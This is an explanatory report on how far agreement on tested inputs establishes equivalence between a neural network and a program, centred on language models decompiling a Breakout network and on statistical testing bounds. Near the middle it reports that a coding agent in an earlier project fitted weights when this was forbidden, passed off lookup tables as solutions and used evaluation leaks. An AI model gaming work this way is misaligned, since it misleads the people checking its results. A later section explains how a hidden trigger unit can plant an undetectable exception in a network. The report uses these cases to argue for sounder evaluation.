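# What input-output agreement between a neural network and a program can establish about equivalence

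## What is compared, and what can "equivalent" mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose details come from training, whereas a programmer writes the details of an ordinary program. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the positions of objects in a game, multiplies and adds them in layers, and outputs another list, such as one score for each available action. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, which then stay fixed, so in the simplest case the same input always produces the same scores. Changing the weights changes the function, and even a small edit can have a large effect. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, changed 0.016% of the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and that the smaller model's score on the mathematics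 benchmark MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

A program also turns inputs into outputs, but a person can read the route. It consists of explicit steps that store their results in named variables:

```
kept    = the positive numbers in the input list
doubled = every number in kept, times 2
return doubled, largest first
```

For the list −2, 10, 3, −4, 5, 2 this program returns 20, 10, 6, 4.

A neural network's weights are hard to read, so researchers try to derive readable programs from them, which is called decompilation. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did this for small Transformers (the network design behind current language models) that they had trained on simple tasks. Programs extracted from another small network, which plays the video game Breakout, matched it on all 49,189 moves tested. Calling such a program "equivalent" to the network can mean several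 different things.

The evidence in the Breakout case comes from a response-level test, which feeds the same input to network and program and compares only their outputs. *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* (Mandal, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) defines equivalence as exactly what such a test can show. Given a finite set $S$ of inputs $I_1, \dots, I_m$ with their outputs $O_1, \dots, O_m$, two programs are equivalent under $S$ if both return $O_j$ for every $I_j$. The paper uses this definition because its problem is to build a program from examples when the target program is unknown, so only the examples are available for comparison.

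Whether two programs are equivalent under $S$ depends on which inputs $S$ contains. Suppose a second program first doubles every number, then keeps the results above 3 and sorts them. For the list above, it also returns 20, 10, 6, 4, so the two programs are equivalent under the set that contains only this example. But for a list that contains only 1, the first program returns 2 and the second returns an empty list.

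### Observation, domain and determinism

A very small network shows how much a verdict of "equivalent" depends on what the tester decides beforehand. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, use one with two inputs, two internal units and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; -2x_1 + x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 + 1)$$

$$y_1 = 2h_1 - h_2 + 2, \qquad y_2 = -h_1 - 2h_2 + 2$$

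Twelve weights and constants determine the function. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be scores for two actions. The decision is the action with the higher score, or action 1 if the scores tie. The paper restricts both inputs to values between 0 and 1. This report adds the programs below as illustrations, and a reader can check them by hand.

Program A is a single line that returns action 1. Subtracting the network's scores gives $y_1 - y_2 = 3h_1 + h_2$, and neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can be negative, so action 1's score is never lower than action 2's. Program A therefore matches the network on every input if the observation (the part of the output being compared) is the chosen action. If the observation is the pair of scores, A is not a candidate for equivalence, because it produces no scores.

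There are several settings between these two. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define strict equivalence, where all output values are identical, and approximate equivalence, where the distance between the two output vectors stays below some tolerance $\epsilon$. They also define equivalence of ranking, and equivalence of the top-ranked answer alone. Their example is a pair of classifiers with outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). Both rank the three classes in the same order. Their scores differ by at most 0.1, so under the largest-difference measure the pair passes at a tolerance of 0.15 and fails at 0.05. The paper points out that approximate equivalence need not carry over from one comparison to the next. If a first system lies within $\epsilon$ of a second, and the second within $\epsilon$ of a third, the first and third can still be almost $2\epsilon$ apart, so differences can accumulate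 over a chain of simplifications even when each step passes.

Program B does produce scores:

```
if 2*x1 <= x2 + 1:
    y1 = 3 - 5*x1
    y2 = -1 - 5*x2
else:
    y1 = 1 - x1 - 2*x2
    y2 = -2*x1 - 4*x2
```

Program B's scores match the network's exactly for all inputs between 0 and 1, but not at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -2$. There the network's scores are 2 and 2, so it outputs action 1, while B's are 5 and 8, so it returns action 2. Whether B is equivalent to the network therefore depends on the input domain, the set of inputs that the equivalence claim covers.

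Formal definitions of equivalence specify the domain. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) restates definitions by Kleine Büning and colleagues, which require the outputs to be close, or the top answers to be the same, for every input in a given subset of possible inputs. For a game-playing network, the domain might be every position that can arise in play, or every array of numbers that fits the input layer, though most such arrays correspond to no position. For its puzzle *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street gave solvers the full weights of a network built to output 0 for almost all inputs. A program that always returned 0 would agree with that network on almost all inputs but would not reproduce its behavior on the rest.

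The third decision depends on whether the system under test is deterministic or random. The tiny network is deterministic, so it gives one answer for each input. Suppose instead that the scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 serve as probabilities and a random draw picks the action. Two independent runs of the same network then pick the same action with probability $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, while a program that always returns action 2 agrees with the network half the time. If the tester counts matches between single draws, this crude deterministic program scores higher than an exact copy of the network. For random systems, it makes more sense to compare the probability of each output. Otherwise, the tester has to give both systems the same random numbers.

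Differences between random systems also come in degrees. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, measures them by how well a judge can tell two systems apart. The judge's distinguishing advantage is $|2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$, which is 0 for a judge who does no better than chance and 1 for a judge who is always right (or always wrong, since consistent error also separates the systems). Brunet studies AI imitations of particular people, not game-playing networks, but in both cases the measured degree of sameness depends on the observer and the test protocol as well as the systems, so a more patient judge might find a difference that another missed.

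Some networks carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The tester then has to compare responses to whole sequences of inputs, from a specified starting state. Brunet describes a series of conditions, with equivalence over one input and its output, then over two such pairs, and so on, each at least as strict as the one before. Two systems whose outputs first differ at the tenth input satisfy the first nine conditions but fail the tenth.

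### What a system computes and how

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a procedure for computing the output from the input. Different algorithms can compute the same function, as different sorting methods do. On inputs between 0 and 1, program B and the tiny network compute the same function using different algorithms. In B's first branch, $y_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone. In the network, both internal units mix both inputs, and the contributions of $x_2$ cancel only when the units combine at the output. No variable in B holds the value of $h_1$ or $h_2$.

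This distinction matters in practice for trained networks and other learned models. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, discuss the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that, on many prediction tasks, several models perform almost equally well while relying on different features or structures. Similar performance is a looser kind of sameness than the one between B and the network, because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

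Researchers who study how networks work therefore look inside them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner contrasts merely behavioural methods with interventionist ones, which change something inside a network and observe the effect, and argues that the latter are a promising way to understand how networks process information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field partly by the explanations of networks it produces, which are causal, mechanistic and falsifiable. They call the fit between such an explanation and the network "explanatory faithfulness". An explanation of this kind has to describe at least part of how the network gets from input to output.

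### Six notions of equivalence

*Behavioural fidelity* is the probability that a program's observation $P(x)$ matches the network's observation $N(x)$ on an input $x$ drawn from a stated distribution $D$, written $\Pr_{x \sim D}[P(x) = N(x)]$. The term comes from research on model extraction, the copying of networks, where *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes it from task accuracy. Fidelity measures agreement with the network's answers, including its errors, while accuracy measures agreement with the correct answers. A Breakout program that corrected the network's mistakes would therefore play better but have lower fidelity.

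Two systems are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same observation on every input in the stated domain, however they compute it. This implies a fidelity of 1 on every distribution over that domain, as *SNIFF* (2020) notes. The standard is hard to meet even between two networks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that randomness in training, including the small amount from the graphics processor alone, prevents anyone from training two identical models.

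*Bisimulation* applies to systems with states. It is a relation between the states of two systems in which related states give the same outputs and each step of one can be matched by a step of the other to related states. Imagine a network whose memory is a number that flips between 0.9 and −0.9 with each input, and a program whose memory flips between true and false. Pairing the positive number with true and the negative one with false gives a bisimulation, provided that the outputs agree in each pair. A network without memory has only one state between inputs, and for it the condition comes down to functional equivalence. (Theorems exist on when matching outputs guarantee such a relation.)

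A *causal abstraction* maps a network's activations, the values of its internal units, to a program's variables so that interventions on either side have corresponding effects. The standard check, called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another and tests whether the network's output changes as the program's does under the matching replacement. In the tiny network, $h_2$ is 1 for the input (0, 0) and 4 for the input (1, 1). Putting the 4 into the run on (0, 0) changes the scores from 3 and −1 to 0 and −7. A program that has its own $h_2$ gives the same scores after the same replacement, but program B has no such variable to overwrite.

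*Semantic content* is what an internal variable stands for, as distinct from its role in producing outputs. A programmer may name a variable `ball_x` to mean the ball's horizontal position, but renaming it `q7` changes no step and no output. So claiming that a network activation represents the ball's position goes beyond claiming which values the activation takes and what they cause.

*Full program compression* has no settled definition. Vidal and Ferry list compressing models without altering their behaviour as one of the tasks for optimisation methods, but a smaller network would fit that description as well as a program would. Here it means finding a program that, with any corrections it needs, reproduces the network's complete function, where the program and corrections together take fewer bits than the network's own description. The corrections might be a list of the inputs on which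 the program is wrong, with the right outputs. A stronger definition also requires the program to reproduce the network's internal computation.

### Why these notions do not form a ladder

Some of these claims imply others. Identical scores guarantee an identical ranking, and an identical ranking guarantees the same top choice. The tiny network shows that the rest can't be ordered this way, with fidelity as the weakest claim and compression or content as the strongest. Program C in the table is the network's own four equations written as code, with variables for $h_1$ and $h_2$ and all twelve numbers in place.

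| | Same action, all inputs | Same scores, inputs from 0 to 1 | Same scores, all inputs | Same internal values | Shorter than the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (always action 1) | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Program B (two cases) | no | yes | no | no | hardly |
| Program C (equations typed out) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Program A is as short as a program can be and matches every action, but nothing in it corresponds to the network's internal units. Program C matches everything inside the network but is no smaller. A network of any size can be transcribed this way, into a program with as many numbers as the network has weights, but few people would accept the result as an explanation. Whether A counts as a compression depends on which outputs are observed. It compresses the function from inputs to actions but does not reproduce the function from inputs to scores.

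A network and a program can match well on several notions of equivalence at once, but such matches are easiest to get when the network is compiled from the program. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. According to Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), any RASP program can be compiled into a Transformer, but the reverse does not hold. *Tracr* is a tool for this kind of compilation, and *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes a model trained to translate the compiled weights back into the original code. Compiled weights are known in advance to come from a program, but there is no such assurance for weights learned from data, and Huang and colleagues limit their own positive result to small models and simple tasks.

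Semantic content is the hardest kind of equivalence to rank as stronger or weaker than the others. A program might correctly identify the activation that represents the ball's position but apply a wrong rule for moving the paddle. Its fidelity would be low because its outputs would often differ from the network's, even though it was right about what that activation represents. Another program might return every move correctly even though all its variables are misnamed.

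## What happened when programs read from a network's weights matched all its moves?

The Breakout network comes from the same work as the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B. In November 2026 Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a neural network directly, as text, without training it. For one test they used the Breakout game from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10×10 board. Astra had to produce the network in a single reply and could not run any code. Its network scored 517, while a network with the same layers scored 25 after 500 million steps of training by trial and error. (That baseline is probably weak, since other researchers have trained networks to about 679 on this game.)

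A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). They asked Astra for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspected that Astra first designs a strategy and then encodes it in weights. If so, the strategy should be readable from the weights, so they asked two language models to try to read it.

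### The decompilation

The network takes 600 inputs, which are six copies of the board with one copy for each kind of object. Two layers of 32 units follow, and then six scores, one for each action. With one added constant per unit, that makes

$$(600 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 6 + 6) = 20{,}486$$

adjustable numbers. In the network from the original post, only 815 of them differ from zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Goworek and colleagues do not say outright that this is the Astra network they decompiled, but they give the same share of non-zero weights for it, 4%.

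The two decompilers were Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and Astra itself. Each worked in a separate folder that held the weights, a description of the layers, and the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or any single layer of it on an input, or to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

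Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both also averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. If a move can earn at most one point, those games contain at least half a million moves, many more than the first test covered. But comparing average scores is a coarser check, because a program could choose a different move from the network's without changing its score.

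The two models also explained how the network plays in the same way. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving. Four more predict the column where the ball will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Astra had described this design when it wrote the network.

Neither decompiler found any connection from the bricks to the rest of the network. The network plays Breakout by returning the ball, without aiming. Reading the weights can show that the bricks never affect the move, which a sample of outputs can't. The copy of the board that records the bricks has 100 cells, so it can take $2^{100}$ different values, too many to test. But if every weight leading out of those cells is zero, none of those values can change the move.

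### Runs without the rules, and runs on bad networks

Goworek and colleagues repeated the exercise without giving the decompilers any information about the game. Opus 5.5 and Astra again wrote programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation. Both inferred that the inputs form a 10×10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. Opus 5.5 used about 46,000 output tokens (word fragments), up from 37,000 when it had the rules, and Astra used about 21,000, up from 9,000.

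The same two models then decompiled Breakout networks that other language models had written. One by Opus 5.5 scored 336, one by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14, and one by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1. The programs matched these networks in every game state tested, "flaws included". GPT-5.6 Sol also decompiled Astra's network without a mismatch, although it could not write a strong Breakout network itself.

The programs for Astra's network matched it even on boards that cannot occur in play, but Opus 5.5's network can be turned into exact rules only for boards that can. Goworek and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the weights. The units that make the decision in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, while the corresponding weights in Opus 5.5's network are 3 or −3.

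The size of a weight affects how well an if-then rule can replace a unit. Suppose a unit outputs $\tanh(wx)$, a smooth curve from −1 to 1, where $w$ is the weight and $x$ the input. At $x = 1$, a weight of 3 gives 0.995 and a weight of 200 gives 1 to many decimal places, so an if-then rule can replace either unit with little or no error. At $x = 0.1$, the weight of 200 still gives 1, but the weight of 3 gives 0.29, which is neither on nor off. If real games never produce in-between inputs, the rule works for both units in play. A board with two balls might produce such an input, and the rule would then fail for the unit with the smaller weight. So a program can be functionally equivalent to Opus 5.5's network over possible boards but not over all arrays of inputs.

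### Why it matters where the program came from

It is easy to write a program that matches 49,189 of the network's moves. The program can look up each state in a table of the network's recorded moves. The match is then guaranteed, so nobody learns anything about the network from it. Growing a tree of if-then rules until it reproduces every recorded move is less crude, but its match on the recorded states has the same weakness, because the tree was fitted to those moves.

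The test can expose errors in a program derived only from the weights. Its author concluded from the weights that the network moves the paddle towards the predicted landing column, which fixed the program's move in every state before the author saw the network's. If the author had misread a sign or missed a unit, some of the 49,189 comparisons would probably have shown a mismatch. None did, which makes the result impressive.

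A fitted program can also make risky predictions, if the tester uses fresh states that played no part in the fitting. Passing would be good evidence that the program will go on matching in states of that kind. It would say little about whether anyone had understood the weights, because nobody had looked at them. In the Turing experiment the match supports the program and also the reading of the weights that produced it. (How far either kind of success extends to untested states is a statistical question, and Goworek and colleagues do not say how they drew their 49,189.)

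All of this assumes that the decompilers used the weights. But they also had the rules of Breakout, and a capable language model can write a decent Breakout player from the rules alone. Such a program would agree with the network much of the time, because any competent player moves left when the ball is about to land two columns to the left. Goworek and colleagues do not report how often an unrelated good player would match Astra's network. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how many of the 49,189 matches such a player would also have produced.

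### Agreement on mistakes

Matches on bad moves help with this problem. A program might match the network in a given state because the decompiler read the weights correctly or because it wrote a sensible player from the rules. Both explanations predict a match where the network makes the obvious move, so such a match does not help to choose between them. Where the network makes a blunder that a sensible player would make one time in five, a match is five times as likely if the decompiler read the weights correctly. Ten independent blunders of this kind, all matched, would favour that explanation by a factor of $5^{10}$, or almost ten million.

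But blunders are rarely independent. One misplaced weight can spoil the network's move in a thousand similar states, and a program that reproduces that flaw will match in all of them. Some mistakes also come naturally. Two beginners who both forget that the ball bounces off walls will miss the same shots, although neither has copied the other. The best evidence would be a shared flaw so odd that nobody would arrive at it without reading the weights. Goworek and colleagues report that the programs reproduced the networks' flaws but do not list the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how odd they were.

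The scores in the working note support the same argument, though more roughly. When the team asked the models for the best Breakout program they could write, one program by Astra scored 695.7 and one by Opus 5.5 scored 626.1. The programs decompiled from Astra's network scored 502.9. If the decompilers had ignored the weights and written their own best players, their programs should have outscored the network and disagreed with it. This explanation is even less plausible for the networks that scored 14 and 1, since a program written to play well could hardly match a network that almost never scores.

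Good moves can be informative too, when a state allows more than one. While the ball is moving up, there is often time to spare, so one good player might move the paddle at once and another might wait. Matching the network in those states takes more than playing well. It would therefore be more useful to sort the 49,189 states by how many reasonable moves each one allows than by whether the network's move was good or bad.

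### Other explanations for the match

The runs without any game description weaken the objection about the rules but do not remove it. Breakout is famous, MinAtar is public, and Goworek and colleagues note that Astra can name the MinAtar games from memory. A model that recognises a ball and a paddle in the weights can fill in the rest from what it knows. But its program still had to match the network's move in every board situation, and general familiarity with Breakout would not be enough to reproduce a particular network's quirks.

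A second worry is that Astra was decompiling a network it had written itself, so it might have recognised its own design habits. Opus 5.5 comes from a different company and did equally well, so this familiarity is not the whole explanation. But the two models' Breakout networks follow similar plans, although the wiring differs, so Opus 5.5's result is less independent than it looks. A network built on an unusual plan would be a harder test. Goworek and colleagues did commission networks for two altered versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's networks for these averaged 515, which is evidence against its having recalled a stored network, but the team reports no decompilations of the networks for the altered games.

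The weakest part of the design is the rule against running the network, because nothing enforced it. If a decompiler had run the network, compared its moves with those of a draft program and corrected the draft, the result would have been a fitted program, and the perfect match would lose most of its meaning. Goworek and colleagues say that another agent checked afterwards and found no breach. That helps, but language models, chiefly Opus 5.5 and Astra, also wrote most of the team's code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. A mistake in the comparison script could also produce a perfect score.

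This concern has precedent. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Chandan Singh had a coding agent set every weight of small Transformers by hand. Singh documented forbidden fitting, lookup tables presented as solutions, and leaks from the evaluation. Lehmann therefore ran the weight-writing code in a sandbox that blocked training, searching over weights and simulating the game. Running the decompilation in a similar sandbox, where the network can't be executed, would settle the question with little effort.

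### A network that began as a program

Suppose that the decompilers followed every instruction and that the comparison script works. The result would still come from an unusual kind of network. Astra's non-zero weights have a typical (median) size of 10. A Breakout network trained in the ordinary way uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues call the written networks "compiled programs", and several critics of the original post took a similar view within days. According to the working note, Andreas Maier argued that writing a network from scratch amounts to compiling a hand-designed program, and Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of the post's experiments relied on raw weights alone. (The note also cites a finding by Curtis Pyke that the mathematics gain in Qwen3.5-0.8B came from stopping the model from looping, and that it shrinks sharply under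 other sampling settings.)

Lehmann found the same signature on a larger scale. He asked language models to write networks for 20 unpublished games. When the models could choose the layers, the four strongest produced networks in which 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The weights implemented Boolean logic, for example by computing AND as a product. In single attempts, a model's network solved at least half of a game's test episodes only if the same model's Python program did too. This held in all 51 cases with free choice of layers. Lehmann suspects that the models work out a program first and then express it in weights, but he warns that the pattern of successes does not prove this, because any output format harder than Python would produce it.

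Tracr, the compiler for RASP programs, removes that uncertainty because a person writes the source program and Tracr translates it by fixed rules. A tester can then check whether a decompiled program gives the same outputs as the source and whether it has the same steps. For the Breakout network, only the check on outputs gives a firm answer, because there is no source code to compare with and Astra's reasoning is hidden. The steps can only be compared with a short description of the design. Both decompilers' readings fit that description, which is some evidence that they are right, but many different programs predict a landing column and move a paddle towards it.

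A description by the network's author can also be wrong. Tracr's translation is exact, but a language model may write weights that don't do what it intended. Lehmann tested the descriptions of five strong networks by recording predictions of what would happen if the parts named by their authors were disabled, then disabling them. Fourteen of the 17 predictions were correct. In one network, disabling the part that its author called a flood fill (a procedure that spreads outward from cell to cell) cut success from 97% to zero. So these descriptions are usually informative, but they can't replace a source program.

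Trained networks are harder to decompile, and Goworek and colleagues do not report doing so. Huang and colleagues did recover programs from small trained Transformers, using a purpose-built method. The evidence on whether language models can read weights is less encouraging. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained image classifiers, with no tools. In one test he rearranged the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. Opus 5.5 correctly worked out from the weights which four outputs belonged together, but it then named the classes from memory, in their usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong.

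Opus 5.5 could use Python in the Breakout experiment but not in Ahmed's, so the two results are not directly comparable. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network for handwritten digits, a task that no obvious program solves, and the results were poor. The natural next experiment is to give the decompilers a trained Breakout network, forbid them to run it, and count the mismatches.

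## How far does agreement on tested inputs carry to untested ones?

However many tests a program passes, it might fail the next one. But a clean run does limit how often the program can differ from the network, provided that the tester draws each input independently and at random from the distribution $D$ that the claim is about. Let $p$ be the disagreement rate, the chance that program and network differ on an input from $D$, so that behavioural fidelity is $1-p$. The chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence:

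$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 49,189 tests with no disagreements, the bound is 0.0061%, or about one state in 16,400.

The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this program's mismatch rate is below the bound. If the true rate were above 0.0061%, fewer than one test run in twenty would find no mismatches. Someone with other reasons to trust the program, such as having checked the decompiler's interpretation of the weights, may reasonably believe that the rate is exactly zero, but the tests alone can't show it. A single mismatch among the 49,189 states would have refuted functional equivalence, but it would hardly have mattered for behavioural fidelity, because the bound would have risen only to about 0.0096%.

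A small disagreement rate per move can add up over a game. The chance of at least one disagreement in a game is at most the sum of the chances at each move (the union bound). At 0.0061% per move, that is at most 6.1% for a game of 1,000 moves. The bound holds even if the moves are not independent. If disagreements cluster in a few games, the true chance is lower.

Real games are probably longer than 1,000 moves. The Breakout network averages about 503 points, and the ball usually has to travel to the bricks and back between points. At ten moves per point, a game would last about 5,000 moves, and the upper bound on the chance of a disagreement somewhere in it would be 30%. Lowering the bound below 1% for a 1,000-move game would take about 300,000 tests with no disagreements.

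### Moves from the same game

All of this assumes independent draws, but successive moves in a game are far from independent. From one move to the next, the ball travels one step, the paddle shifts one step or stays, and the rest of the board hardly changes. A tester who compares 49 moves from each of 1,000 games has 49,000 comparisons but only 1,000 independent draws.

Suppose a certain situation arises in 0.2% of games, and the program gets every move wrong in those games. The disagreement rate is then 0.2% of moves, 33 times the bound above. With 49,189 independent states, the chance of missing this flaw would be practically zero. But with 1,000 games, the chance that none contains the situation is $0.998^{1000}$, or 13.5%.

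The remedy is to count games. If 1,000 independent games show no mismatch, then at 95% confidence at most 0.3% of games would show a mismatch under the same test. If the tester compared every move, this is a better guarantee per game than the 6.1% above. But it is a much weaker guarantee per move, since every move in that 0.3% of games might be wrong. The guarantee is weaker still if the tester compared only 49 moves from each game, because a game with one wrong move in 1,000 would then pass about 95% of the time.

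Goworek and colleagues do not say how they drew their states, so several bounds are possible:

| How the tester chose the states | Independent draws | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One random state from each of 49,189 games | 49,189 | 0.006% of states |
| Every move of 1,000 games | 1,000 | 0.3% of games |
| Every move of 98 games | 98 | 3% of games |
| Every move of 10 games | 10 | 26% of games |

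The 49,189 states can't include every move from the 1,000 games the team scored, since those games contained at least half a million moves. If the states are every move from complete games with average scores, they come from at most about 98 games, or about ten if each point took ten moves. But Goworek and colleagues conclude that the decompiled program "plays exactly the same games" as the network. If they checked this move by move over the 1,000 scored games, the 0.3% bound applies. A sentence on how the team sampled the states would settle which row of the table is right.

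Each of these bounds applies to one program and one network, not to the decompilers in general. The team reports only about ten decompilations. Even if these were independent, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a 26% failure rate for the next network of the same kind. They were not independent, because the same few models and networks appear several times.

### Programs fitted to the tests

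The bound also requires that the tester settle on the program before seeing the results. Suppose instead that someone tries $K$ candidate programs and keeps one that matches every test. Each candidate with a disagreement rate of $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of surviving by luck, so the chance that at least one bad candidate survives can be as high as $K(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3 + \ln K}{n}.$$

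With a million candidates and 49,189 independent tests, the bound rises from 0.006% to 0.034%, which is still small. But a method that could have returned any text of 1,000 bytes has $2^{8000}$ candidates, and its bound is about 11%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a sensibly fitted program may do far better. It still quantifies the advantage of a program derived from the weights alone, which gets the 0.006% bound without further tests. A fitted program needs 49,189 new tests to get the same bound.

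### Inputs from somewhere else

A program that rarely disagrees with a network on one distribution of inputs can disagree with it often on another. The Breakout network is good at keeping its paddle near the column where the ball will land, so its own games contain few boards with the paddle far away. If the program took over midway through a bad player's game, it would face many such boards. Any mistakes on them would have barely affected the disagreement rate measured on the network's own games.

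The effect of a shift is bounded if no state is more than $r$ times as likely in the new distribution as in the old one. Each disagreement is then at most $r$ times as likely as before, so the new disagreement rate is at most $rp$. With $r = 100$, the bound of 0.006% becomes 0.6%. If the new distribution includes states that could never occur in the old one, no such $r$ exists, and the old tests give no bound.

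An example from speech technology shows that a network can make no errors on millions of inputs and still make errors on others. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a network that Gorman and Sproat trained to imitate a hand-built program for number normalisation, which turns written numbers into words. The network made no errors on 22 million training samples or 2.2 million development samples, but made occasional errors on a blind test of 240,000 samples.

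If the development samples were independent tests from the same distribution as the blind test, they would bound the error rate at about 1.4 in a million. At that rate, the blind test would have contained a third of an error on average, with about a 4% chance of two or more. So either the blind test differed from the development set or, perhaps more likely, the development set was no longer a fair test because the researchers had used it to decide when the network was good enough.

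### Rare exceptions

Even perfectly random tests from the right distribution are nearly useless against a rare enough exception. Take a network with 40 inputs that are each 0 or 1, which gives $2^{40}$ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose that it matches a program on all of them except one. A million random tests would find the exception with probability

$$\frac{10^6}{2^{40}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-7},$$

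which is less than one in a million. An even chance of finding it would take about 760 billion random tests.

Such a network is easy to build. Choose a secret pattern of 40 bits that contains $c$ ones. Add one unit to the network, with a weight $a_i$ of 1 wherever the pattern has a one and −1 wherever it has a zero:

$$h = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{40} a_i x_i - c + 1\Big)$$

The sum is $c$ when the input equals the secret pattern and at most $c-1$ otherwise. So $h$ is 1 on the secret input and 0 everywhere else. A large weight from $h$ to one of the output scores can then change the network's decision on that input alone. Jane Street's puzzle network outputs 0 for almost all inputs, so testing alone can likewise miss the exceptions.

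Whether the exception matters depends on the claim. The program's fidelity on random inputs is 0.999999999999, which is good enough for almost any purpose. But the program is not functionally equivalent to the network, and the low rate of disagreement offers no protection if someone who knows the pattern can choose the input. Someone who read the weights might well notice a unit with forty weights of equal size. A tester without access to the weights would need a better search, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks can contain deviations that no efficient querying will find.

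### Searching for a counterexample

Few errors are hidden on purpose, so a directed search can often find errors that random tests miss. Weiss and colleagues showed this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each. They trained the networks to accept or reject strings according to a rule, then tried to extract from each network a finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads.

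Their method uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network answers it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. No practical method answers the second question exactly, so the team approximated it as follows:

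1. Group the network's internal states into a small number of clusters, starting with just one, and treat each cluster as a state of a second automaton.
2. Compare the second automaton with the one that L\* proposed, until they conflict over some string.
3. Run the network on that string. If the proposed automaton gives the wrong answer, return the string to L\* as a counterexample. Otherwise the clusters were too coarse, so split one and start again.

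The search uses the network's internal states to decide where to look, but it checks each candidate against the network's response, so every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network. Finding no counterexample does not establish equivalence, because the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one run, the method accepted a two-state automaton that turned out to match the network poorly.

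One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one the team had supplied at the start.

Random sampling did so badly because it tried too few strings. The strings use 38 characters, so a random six-character string ends in ".net" about once in two million tries, and the sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. The clean test set didn't help much either. Even if its 2,000 strings had been independent draws, they would have bounded the error rate only at 0.15%, and only for strings like those in the set. The team made those by generating valid addresses and altering some of them.

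A second experiment used strings of letters and brackets, which the network should accept only if the brackets balance. Two networks reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. For both, the directed search produced automata that agreed with the network on 99.98% of those strings and handled brackets nested eight deep. Random sampling produced automata that agreed with one network on 87% of the strings and with the other on 94%, and handled nesting only to depths of two and three. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted despite its perfect training accuracy.

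Finding a network's errors is easier than describing the network. For the email network, the last automaton extracted before time ran out had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Extraction worked much better when the network had learned its rule properly. For 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata, the method recovered the exact automaton that had produced the training data.

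*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) later found similar results when it applied the approach to Transformers. The method recovered the correct automaton whenever the Transformer had learned the language. When the Transformer had learned it imperfectly, the method sometimes still returned the correct automaton, which then differed from the Transformer wherever the Transformer was wrong. Such an automaton has high accuracy on the task but lower fidelity to the network.

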